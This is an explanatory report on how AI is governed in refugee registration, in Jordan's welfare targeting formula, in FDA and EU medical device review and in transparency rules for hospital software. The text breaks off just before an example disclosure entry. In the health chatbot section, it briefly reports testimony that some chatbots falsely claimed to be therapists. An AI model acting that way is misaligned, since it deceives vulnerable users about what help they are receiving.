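A European company that sent sensitive data abroad without a legal basis could face fines and lawsuits under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But national regulators cannot enforce their data protection laws against UNHCR, and refugees cannot normally sue it, because the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations shields the UN and its agencies' property from legal process unless the UN waives its immunity.

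UNHCR follows its own data protection policy. A former senior staff member told Human Rights Watch that the policy was meant to match the GDPR, but that the agency had no procedures to enforce it and generally did not conduct impact assessments. This is one person's account, though it is consistent with what UNHCR acknowledged about Bangladesh. UNHCR also said it could not release its agreement with Bangladesh without the government's permission, so the refugees could not read the terms on which UNHCR shared their data.

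Immunity serves a good purpose, since without it a host government could use its own courts to seize refugees' files. In Bangladesh, however, UNHCR shared the data with the government by agreement, so immunity did not protect the data, though it still protected the agency from the refugees' claims.

The families who lost their rations in 2025 staged a sit-in, wrote to the authorities and complained to four UN special rapporteurs. These independent experts can question UNHCR publicly but cannot order it to restore the rations.

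### Who can search the Rohingya database now

Bangladesh has since gained much wider access. In March 2025, Rohingya Khobor's *Rohingya Reject UNHCR-Bangladesh Biometric Data Agreement, Fear Persecution* (2025) reported strong opposition in the camps to an agreement that would let the government compare refugee records with its national identity system. UNHCR did not open the database immediately, and bdnews24's *EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'* (2025) reported that the Election Commission was still waiting for access that August.

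UNHCR now lists seven government bodies that will be able to see refugees' data through a new state-built database. They include the home and foreign ministries, the Election Commission, the passport department and the telecommunications regulator. UNHCR expects refugees to benefit, for example by being able to buy SIM cards legally. It promises that no new categories of data will be shared. It also says the change will cover refugees without any action on their part, which means nobody will ask for their consent. UNHCR's 2020 guide to refugee status decisions calls for fresh consent each time information goes to a different third party.

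Bangladesh has assured UNHCR that it will not pass the data to Myanmar. Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugees off food aid list* reported that UNHCR says it does not share the refugees' biometric data with Myanmar either. That may be accurate, but Bangladesh sent the data in the earlier exercise. A refugee who wants to know what Myanmar holds needs to know what both UNHCR and Bangladesh have shared.

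In August 2026 Myanmar's government announced that it had verified 308,797 people in the camps as former residents of Rakhine, according to Reuters' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh, says security issues delaying repatriation* (2026). That is about seven times the 2021 figure and about a quarter of the 1,189,213 refugees counted in UNHCR's *Quarterly Protection & Solutions Report* (2026). Verification does not mean a person has agreed to go back, and Myanmar says returns must wait until Rakhine is safer. Still, decisions made during registration in 2018 could affect whether these people return and on what terms.

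Refugees now have more to lose by refusing. UNHCR's *Operational Update December 2025* (2026) put funding for that year's Rohingya response at $491.7 million of the $934.5 million needed, or 54 percent, though the coordinating group's internal figures suggested 65 percent. UNHCR cited shrinking funds as a reason for stricter checks. But cuts also make refugees more dependent on each remaining ration, and probably leave staff less time to explain what a form means. Vinck and Pham warn that under such pressure agencies may put savings and faster reporting ahead of people's ability to understand, challenge or refuse a system.

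### Jordan's poverty formula

Fairness is also harder when money is short, because somebody has to choose among people who all qualify. Takaful, a state welfare programme for Jordanian citizens, pays poor households 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month. The National Aid Fund, a government agency, runs it with loans and technical help from the World Bank. A humanitarian agency that cannot help everyone in need faces much the same choice, but the people it turns away often have no vote and no claim on the state.

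Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how the Fund selects households:

1. It checks basic eligibility, including whether the household is below the official poverty line.
2. It estimates the household's income and wealth from 57 indicators, such as housing, health, family size and property. The data come from the application form and 37 government agencies.
3. If the applicant has reported a higher income than this estimate, the Fund uses the higher figure. A lower reported income does not replace the estimate.
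4. It ranks the households and pays the poorest first until the places run out.

World Bank staff call this kind of formula a proxy means test because it uses things officials can observe as substitutes for income, which they cannot observe. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the formula involves AI in the narrower sense of a system that learns from data, but the question of fairness is the same either way.

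Some of the indicators used in place of income are unreliable. High electricity use counts as a sign of income, but in a 2020 study almost three-quarters of low-to-middle-income households surveyed in Amman lived in badly insulated flats, which cost more to heat. Owning an old car lowers a family's chances of qualifying for aid, yet villagers in the south used theirs to fetch water. One community activist had six or seven neighbours' cars registered in his name so that they could keep driving and still qualify. The rule thus reduced the accuracy of the government vehicle records that the Fund relies on.

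The application form caused further errors. The Fund did not accept living expenses more than about 20 percent above income, because many applicants had declared high expenses and no income. As a result, a family living on loans from relatives had to appear less needy than it was. Ten applicants said they had overstated their income or understated their expenses to get the form accepted.

The clearest unfairness is that the Fund counts only Jordanians as household members. Jordanian women generally cannot pass their citizenship to their children, so a woman with a Syrian husband and three children counts as a household of one. Her family is less likely to qualify, and if it does, it receives the minimum payment.

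The Fund replied that only owning a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars disqualifies a family outright, and that about a quarter of the families it pays own cars. It refused to publish the full list of indicators and their weights, saying they were for internal use and constantly changing. Applicants were already adjusting their answers to what they guessed the rules were, and nobody can correct a mistake they cannot see, although secrecy may make cheating harder. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective programmes against poverty, and said it was working with the Fund to refine the formula.

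Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews, 45 of them with people who had applied for support. These are too few to estimate how often the formula is wrong, and many applicants could only guess why they had been turned down. The findings about household size, cars and expenses are much better supported because the Fund confirmed them.

### From "fair" to "accurate on average"

In describing the formula, the Jordanian government cites a World Bank simulation on household survey data as evidence that it works. In the simulation, the method "approximates well the poverty level of households". This is a sensible test of a statistical model, but as a test of fairness it leaves out most of what the general principle covers.

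Suppose that 40,000 households in a region need help and that a formula wrongly excludes 12,000 of them, or 30 percent. Women with foreign husbands head 2,000 of the 40,000 households, and the formula excludes 1,800 of these. The error rate is then 90 percent for these women's households and about 27 percent for the rest (10,200 of 38,000). A report that gave only the overall rate of 30 percent would not show this difference.

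The designers might then improve the formula until it excluded only 20 percent of the larger group. The overall error rate would fall to 23.5 percent, and they could truthfully report progress, even though the number of the women's families receiving aid would not have risen.

Even separate figures for each group might not reveal the problem. If the survey used to test the formula also ignored non-Jordanian children, a woman with three such children would appear in it as living alone, and the formula would seem to have ranked her correctly. Someone has to decide that her children count, which is a political judgement that better data would not settle.

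### Why appeals repair so little

Appeals are supposed to correct individual errors that an average hides. In the same example, suppose that one in ten of the 12,000 wrongly excluded households appeals, and half of those appeals succeed. Then 600 of the 1,200 households that appeal get their aid back, and 11,400 households remain excluded.

Even if reviewers decided every appeal correctly, they would restore aid to only 1,200 households, a tenth of those wrongly excluded. Reducing the formula's error rate from 30 to 28 percent would help 800 households, more than the original appeals process did, without requiring any of them to complain. The same limit applies to SAFE AI's right to contest a decision and to appeals against health insurers, since both depend on the person harmed to act first.

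The Fund received about 100,000 appeals from Takaful applicants between January and October 2022. It had 107 employees working on the programme, so even if all of them had worked only on appeals, each would have had about 934 to handle. The Fund reported a 98 percent response rate, but a response did not necessarily address the complaint. One widow who appealed online was told that the Fund had confirmed its decision, but not why. In a 2020 survey by the Fund and UNICEF, 75 percent of applicants did not know that they could give feedback or complain about registration.

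Vinck and Pham argue that no system should help decide who gets aid unless people have a meaningful way to appeal and staff have clear authority to reverse its decisions. Reviewers also need access to records of the system's inputs and outputs, and enough knowledge to recognise its limits. The article is a short commentary and does not test whether these conditions reduce errors. The arithmetic above suggests that staff should also look for wrongly excluded households themselves, for example by visiting a random sample of rejected families.

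Appeals cannot add places, however. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so even a perfect formula would have excluded at least 280,000 of them. Human Rights Watch concluded that Jordan should replace the ranking with universal benefits for children, older people and people with disabilities. It cited an estimate that a modest package would cost less than 1 percent of national income in its first year and just over 2 percent by 2035.

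### Speed, fraud and favouritism

The strongest argument for these tools is speed. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the Fund used its digital systems to pay 237,000 households for three months. Social Policy Association's *Digitising Social Protections*, a critical blog post, accepts that the programme also made it easier to verify incomes. But the programme shifted some of the work to applicants. One man spent about six months collecting documents. Another paid for a bus, for a shop to submit his form and for help withdrawing the money, which left him with 92.5 of his 101 dinars.

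Matching fingerprints can reveal that someone has registered twice, but not whether that person is a refugee. Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* reports that at least 420 of around 500 Bangladeshi families living in one area of the camps were in the Rohingya database. Some camp leaders and registration staff had reportedly taken bribes to enrol Bangladeshis. The new link to the national identity system detects such cases, but often many years later and to the detriment of people who were children when they were registered. Mizanur, aged 21, could not get a passport because his father had registered the whole family for relief. Officials had received about 1,000 requests to remove names. UNHCR described the number of wrong registrations as limited and said it was reviewing the applications.

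A formula ought to reduce favouritism, since an official cannot easily move a relative up the ranking. Yet nine people told Human Rights Watch that they suspected nepotism or corruption in Takaful. Human Rights Watch could not verify this, and because the weights were secret, the Fund could not easily disprove it. The Fund also checked applications through home visits, which reintroduced personal judgement. During one video visit, an interviewer asked a couple to point the camera at "something messy" that would show they were in need.

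Social assistance in Jordan goes mainly to poorer people. Alhawarin and Selwaness (2026), in *Does Social Protection in Jordan Ensure Coverage for Vulnerable Groups?*, used a 2025 survey that included 8,115 Jordanian households. Among the poorest tenth, ranked by assets, 16 percent received non-contributory social assistance, compared with almost none of the richest tenth. The survey probably missed many Takaful payments because people knew the programme by another name, so the true share of the poorest receiving assistance is likely higher. According to National Aid Fund records, Takaful grew from 25,000 households in 2019 to 191,426 in 2024. That expansion may well have helped excluded families more than any change to the targeting formula.

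Refugees in Jordan have no such programme. Alhawarin and Selwaness found that 52 percent of households of forced migrants had some form of social protection in 2025, but only 1 percent did when UN assistance was excluded. Cuts to UN budgets therefore threaten almost all the social protection these families receive.

Jordan is also extending the data system behind Takaful. The World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) describes a plan to use the national registry for five more services, including health insurance and energy support. Its successor, the Jordanian Social Registry, was due by June 2026, after a delay of about six months. Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* (2026) reported in January that work had begun on transitional arrangements for handling complaints. If several services rely on the same record, a family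 could lose its health insurance as well as its cash aid because an old car is still registered to the wrong person.

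## How medical device regulation defines AI safety

Aid organisations mostly judge their own AI systems, but a company that wants to sell diagnostic software usually has to convince an outside reviewer first. In the United States, the reviewer is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including software. In the European Union, it is usually a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to certify devices.

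Medical device regulators decide whether one product is safe and effective enough for its intended use, meaning the purpose its maker declares for it, not whether a company's AI is safe in general. Suppose a company sells software that checks adults' chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue. The company has to show that the software finds collapsed lungs in adults, but not that it detects cancer, works on children or could replace the radiologist.

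Medical device regulation turns the broad principle of safety into a question that reviewers can answer with tests. The OECD asks for systems that work properly under normal use and foreseeable misuse, but it doesn't say how often a system may fail. A reviewer of X-ray software can ask how many collapsed lungs it missed, out of how many, and on whose scans, though the software's maker decides what the question covers.

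### The US route to market

A product is a medical device under US law if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA can infer this intention from advertisements as well as the label. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation for the FDA, lists five kinds of software that Congress excluded from the definition in 2016: software for hospital administration, healthy living, patient records, transferring or displaying data, and some kinds of advice to clinicians.

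The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Most Class I devices need no review before sale, while Class III devices generally need full approval based on clinical evidence. Nearly all AI devices have taken an intermediate route, 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The two products must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety.

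Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing on people, in which researchers follow new patients while clinicians use the device. The maker of the X-ray software could instead run it on stored scans and compare its results with radiologists' readings. The earlier product may also have gained clearance by resembling a still earlier one, so a series of small differences can add up to a large one that nobody has tested directly.

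Makers of AI devices often want to retrain a model after the sale, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they carry. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new submission. For example, the X-ray company might retrain its model on images from a new brand of scanner, provided the new version still finds at least 95 percent of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test scans. It could not use the plan to start offering the software for children, because that would change the intended use.

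The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Under SAFE AI, an aid agency and its supplier negotiate such updates between themselves, whereas a device maker must stay within limits it has agreed with a regulator.

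### Good machine learning practice

In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published ten principles of good machine learning practice. Several of them restate general AI principles as instructions to an engineering team:

- Robustness becomes a rule to keep training data separate from test data, and to test the device in realistic clinical conditions.
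- Fairness becomes a rule that study participants and datasets should represent the intended patients.
- Human oversight becomes a rule to assess how well the clinician and the model perform together, rather than the model alone.
- Accountability over time becomes a rule to monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining them.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which regulators align their rules, issued its own version, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, in January 2025. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, found it practically identical to the 2021 text. The forum's members already review devices in similar ways, so the principles were familiar to them. Without that familiarity, the transplant effect would make such close copying a bad sign.

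The principles are guidance, so a maker does not break the law simply by departing from one. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) begins to add detail by linking the principles to steps in a product's life and listing common evaluation metrics and items for the label. Mittelstadt complained that AI ethics lacked this kind of path from principle to requirement. Listing metrics does not set passing scores, so reviewers still have to decide for each product how many missed cases are too many.

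Fairness lost more of its meaning than the other general AI principles when regulators adapted it for medical devices. A dataset can represent the intended patients accurately and still contain too few members of a small group for the model to work well on them. Reviewers can ask for separate results for that group, but the regulatory principle concerns who is in the data and does not require equal performance.

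### Reports, recalls and the right to sue

US medical device regulation includes reporting duties, recalls and penalties that the general AI principles lack. Once a device is on the market, its maker must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too. Makers usually start recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one. A software recall may involve a correction or a warning to users without removing the product from the market. If a company breaks the rules, the FDA can seek court orders, seize products and pursue fines or criminal charges.

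A patient can report a problem but cannot make the FDA act on it. The patient may be able to sue the maker, though stricter review of the device can make this harder. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full federal approval of a high-risk device blocks many injury claims under state law. Clearance based on similarity to an existing device generally does not block them. A patient injured by a cleared AI product therefore has less protection from the initial review but often more scope to sue.

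### How often AI devices are recalled

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026) is the second of two studies that have matched the FDA's AI devices with its recall records.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3 percent) | 43 (4.8 percent) |
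| Speed | 43.4 percent of recalls came within a year of clearance | Half of the recalled devices were recalled within 458 days |
| Association of recall with missing clinical evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high (95 percent interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard of recall 1.39 times as high (95 percent interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

Most AI devices were never recalled, but the recalls that happened came early. Lee and colleagues found that the share of recalls in the first year was about double the rate earlier research had reported for all 510(k) devices. Of the 182 recalls they counted, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. Others involved physical or biochemical hazards, which may have had nothing to do with AI. They counted a fault several times if it affected several products.

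The two studies differ on whether missing clinical evidence is linked to recalls. Lee and colleagues found a clear association, but Ren and colleagues report an interval that includes no difference and even slightly fewer recalls. Ren and colleagues measured the time to a recall, while Lee and colleagues measured the odds of having one. Both relied on publicly reported evidence, and a company may have run tests that never appeared in the FDA's summary. Poorly tested devices seem likely to fail more often, but these studies do not establish that they do.

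Among recalled devices, 40 percent of those from private companies had no reported clinical validation, compared with 77.7 percent of those from established public companies and 96.9 percent of those from smaller public ones. Lee and colleagues do not give this figure for all 950 devices, so these percentages do not measure how many AI devices reach the market without clinical testing.

Publicly traded companies made 53.2 percent of the devices but accounted for 91.8 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may have pushed these companies to launch too soon. A simpler explanation is that large companies sell more units, which gives users more chances to notice a fault. The analysis did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device.

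The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025), a trade news site, that it could not confirm Lee and colleagues' numbers. Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. Many recalls may mean that a regulator is finding faults quickly, and a missed diagnosis may go unreported because the doctor never learns about the software's mistake.

The slow repairs are more worrying. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

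### Uses and patients outside the declared purpose

The FDA regulates products and generally leaves the practice of medicine to doctors. A radiologist may therefore run the X-ray software on a fifteen-year-old, although the company may not advertise it for that use and the FDA has seen no evidence that it works at that age. Makers must consider foreseeable misuse in their risk analysis, but this protects teenagers less than testing the software on them would. Ren and colleagues found that devices with reports of incorrect use had an estimated hazard of recall 3.33 times as high as devices without them, although the interval (0.97 to 10.71) narrowly includes 1, which would mean no difference.

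Device review also tends to leave out effects on whole groups. A reviewer weighs the benefits and risks for the intended patients, and can accept a device that works less well for some of them if the label discloses the weakness. The reviewer does not ask whether only rich hospitals will buy the device, or whether a health service will use it to justify employing fewer radiologists in poor districts. The OECD and UNESCO principles cover such effects under inclusion and inequality.

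### The January 2026 boundary

Clinical decision support is software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients. The 2016 law excludes it from device regulation if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
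4. It is intended to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA published a strict reading of these criteria in 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that this reading added conditions that were not in the law and held back useful software. The FDA replaced it on 6 January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which was unusual for such a substantial change.

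The current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January. Its main concession concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA still considers this a device, but does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Small changes can take a product back across the line:

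| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversees the product as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of a future heart attack or similar event from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafts a summary and diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image itself |
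| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |

Urgency matters because of automation bias. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry cannot properly check a recommendation, so an alarm for sepsis or stroke still counts as a device. This is a sensible use of research on human error. But while the OECD expects an AI system to be both safe and open to human intervention, the US exclusion means that the prospect of human review can free a product from safety review altogether. The exclusion depends on the maker intending clinicians to be able to review the recommendation, though trials of clinicians using AI are a better guide to whether they do.

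The concession for single recommendations has a further weakness. In one of the FDA's examples, software may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, but that rating may come from the software itself. If the rating is wrong, the doctor sees only one diagnosis, without a list of alternatives that might have prompted a second thought. The maker also initially decides whether the concession applies, without having to submit anything.

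A second guidance document issued on 6 January covers general wellness products. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026), it continues to leave low-risk products unregulated. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises makers that they have to avoid claims about specific diseases. A watch that helps people sleep better can be a wellness product, but one that detects sleep apnoea is a medical device.

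Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on clinical evaluation of medical software the day after issuing both documents. When the FDA reissued its decision support guidance three weeks later, it still listed the international forum's version of the withdrawn guidance among its "existing policies".

### Health chatbots

The four criteria cover only software for health professionals. Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives patients or caregivers recommendations about disease meets the definition of a device. Commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive, although a chatbot can tell a user how to treat chest pain. Their makers offer them as general assistants, and a product's intended use depends mainly on what its maker claims.

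Device law could therefore apply differently to the same language model depending on how a company sells it. One company could build it into a reference tool for doctors and perhaps avoid device law through the four criteria. Another could sell it as a treatment for depression and need the FDA's authorisation. A third could offer it as a general assistant, and a depressed teenager could ask it the same questions with no medical review. The teenager has the least protection of the three users and is probably the least able to recognise a bad answer.

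By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI. But William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for mental health, and that some chatbots falsely claimed to be therapists. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work. Comparative law suggested that companies under a strong duty would change how they describe their products, and generative AI tools look like a clear case.

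In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither guidance nor a proposal. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA lists unclear boundaries of intended use among the risks of generative AI. Yet Covington found that the FDA's paper does not address which generative tools count as devices, which is what many developers most need to know.

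*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains a framework with two scales for tools that are devices. One runs from software that only informs, through software that directs or takes action under a clinician's supervision, to software that acts alone. The other measures how much harm a wrong output could cause. Because nobody can test every possible conversation, the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on medical training. A product would first be tested on benchmarks of knowledge and safety. It might then be tested with actors playing patients, or run alongside clinicians without affecting care.

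The FDA would evaluate the finished product, even if it runs on another company's general model. The developer of that model could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about it. Lenz objects that the paper does not explain how a maker should set acceptance criteria for a product whose outputs vary and which may keep changing. Lenz thinks this question should have come before the choice of tests.

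### Medical AI under two EU laws

European device law also starts from the maker's declared purpose, but it has no equivalent of the US exclusion for advice that a doctor can review. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs at least in Class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes, and needs certification by a notified body. A tool that recommends antibiotics could require outside review in Europe but not in the United States.

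The AI Act adds a second set of duties. An AI device that needs assessment by a notified body is automatically high-risk, and Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* notes that only a narrow group of self-certified devices may avoid this classification. The maker of a high-risk device has to keep logs, design for human oversight and examine its data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination. Device law tends to lose the concern for groups, and the duty to check for bias restores some of it. A general chatbot is not a medical device in Europe merely because people ask it about their symptoms, but its provider has to make clear that they are talking to a machine.

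Device makers wanted to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. The European Commission proposed something similar in December 2025, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The proposal would have moved medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. The European Parliament backed the move in March 2026 in its amendments to the Digital Omnibus, a law revising the AI Act, but the final compromise left it out.

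The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744 and took effect three days later, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records. It changed the dates more than the scope:

- The high-risk duties for AI in medical devices start in August 2028, a year later than the AI Act originally provided.
- The triage of emergency patients is an Annex III use, so its duties start earlier, in December 2027.
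- Machinery moved to Section B, while medical devices stayed in Section A.
- The deal narrowed the term "safety component". Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* explains that functions which only assist users or improve performance would not automatically be high-risk, as long as their failure would not endanger anyone.

Because of the delay, European patients will wait longer for the AI Act's additional protection. Device law still provides for safety review in the meantime.

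### The case for lighter rules, and the reply

Device makers argue that complying with two overlapping laws costs money without making products safer. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a technology trade association, claims that the exemption for machinery will save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in its first year. It adds that 95 percent of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized and will get no such relief. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) also regrets that industrial AI won an exemption after German pressure and medical devices did not.

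The cost figure is a maximum, concerns machinery and comes from an interested party. The AI Act also allows makers to combine the documents and tests for both laws, and a qualified notified body can check them together. The complaint is strongest where the two laws require the same risk analysis in different words, and much weaker for the duty to look for discrimination, which device law does not clearly contain.

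In the United States the argument is mainly about speed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-scale framework but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products, discourage investment and let other countries take the lead in medical AI. Patients are harmed if a good diagnostic tool arrives two years late, and the resulting deaths never appear in a recall database. FDA officials have similar aims. In a press release on the discussion paper (FDA, 2026), the head of the agency's device centre describes an approach that both protects patients and advances innovation.

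Not all companies want less regulation. Sharif Vakili, whose company UpDoc uses AI agents to follow up with patients between visits, told MedTech Dive that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules or a backlash against bad actors.

One compromise would accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA is trying a version of this in its TEMPO pilot, which lets companies collect data from real patients while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. Lenz observes that the FDA has suggested such trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them.

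The recall data are a reason to be cautious about relying on later monitoring, which is a poor substitute for earlier tests if faults tend to appear in the first year and many recalls stay open for years. Lee and colleagues would prefer regulators to require prospective evaluation, or to issue time-limited clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Time-limited clearances would keep the early access that makers want and give them a strong reason to finish the study.

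Someone also has to do the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's attention to it but considered current standards too loose. She thought vendors should ensure that their products keep working, and told MedTech Dive that in her experience "that's not always happening". In comments on the FDA's paper, groups representing healthcare providers also wanted developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes their campaign. The providers also have an interest in this arrangement because they would bear less of the blame.

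The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The most radical suggestion in the wider debate concerns products outside the FDA's reach. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not their makers market them for health. Regulators would then have to look at how people use a product, and a company could no longer avoid review by limiting its claims about the product. It would also be hard to decide which products to exclude, since people ask search engines about their symptoms too.

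## Transparency requirements for AI in hospital software

US hospitals often get predictive AI from the company that supplies their electronic health record software, which holds patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. From January 2025, a federal rule required these companies to tell hospitals how their predictive models worked and how well they performed, making transparency one of the few general AI principles to become a specific legal duty. In October 2026 the government finalised the repeal of that requirement, which ends on 28 December, just under two years after it took effect.

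### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics and fluids early. Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that repeatedly scored each inpatient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff when the score was high. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 1 was a regression with fixed coefficients, so every hospital used the same formula.

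Epic developed its sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It told customers that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside Epic had published a proper test of it.

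*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the figures Epic had reported.

With the alert set at a score within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 percent of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent). Of the flagged patients, 12 percent had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight to find one case. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics, and these were the patients it could have helped most.

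Epic objected that each hospital has to choose its own alert threshold. The threshold does affect the number of alerts and missed cases, but the AUC covers all thresholds, so a different one could not have closed the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Michigan was only one hospital, but results elsewhere also varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version. Epic's own figures were at the top of that range, and a hospital that had only those figures could not tell where in the range it would fall.

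### What vendors had to disclose under HTI-1

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for health record software. Vendors do not have to take part, but hospitals rely on certified software to participate in some Medicare programmes. According to the National Law Review, more than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians use certified software. In January 2024 ONC published a rule called HTI-1, which made transparency about predictive models a condition of certification.

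The rule applied to any tool that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis (quoted in Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). This included a simple regression like the first Epic model as well as a large language model that suggested diagnoses. Vendors had to describe only the tools they supplied as part of their certified software. If a hospital built its own model or bought one elsewhere, the record software had to provide fields for the same information, but nobody had to fill them in.

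The vendor had to provide 31 pieces of information, which ONC called source attributes, about each of its own predictive tools. These covered the tool's developer and funding, its purpose and limits, its training data, its test results, and the plans for monitoring and updating it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that the descriptions had to be in plain language and that users could reach them directly on the screen, by clicking further, or through a link. The hospital decided which of its staff had access. Patients had no right to see the attributes, but vendors had to publish a summary of how they managed their models' risks.

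A vendor had to complete most fields. For some, including those on testing outside the original data, it could state that the information was not available, but it could not leave them empty. ONC could require a vendor to correct a breach and could ultimately suspend or terminate its certification. It had held these powers since 2016 (Federal Register, 2025). HTI-1 set no minimum score, so a vendor with a poor model complied with the rule if it described the model accurately.

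### An entry for a sepsis alert

Suppose a vendor offers an invented sepsis alert to a 60-bed rural hospital. A shortened version of its entry might look like this:

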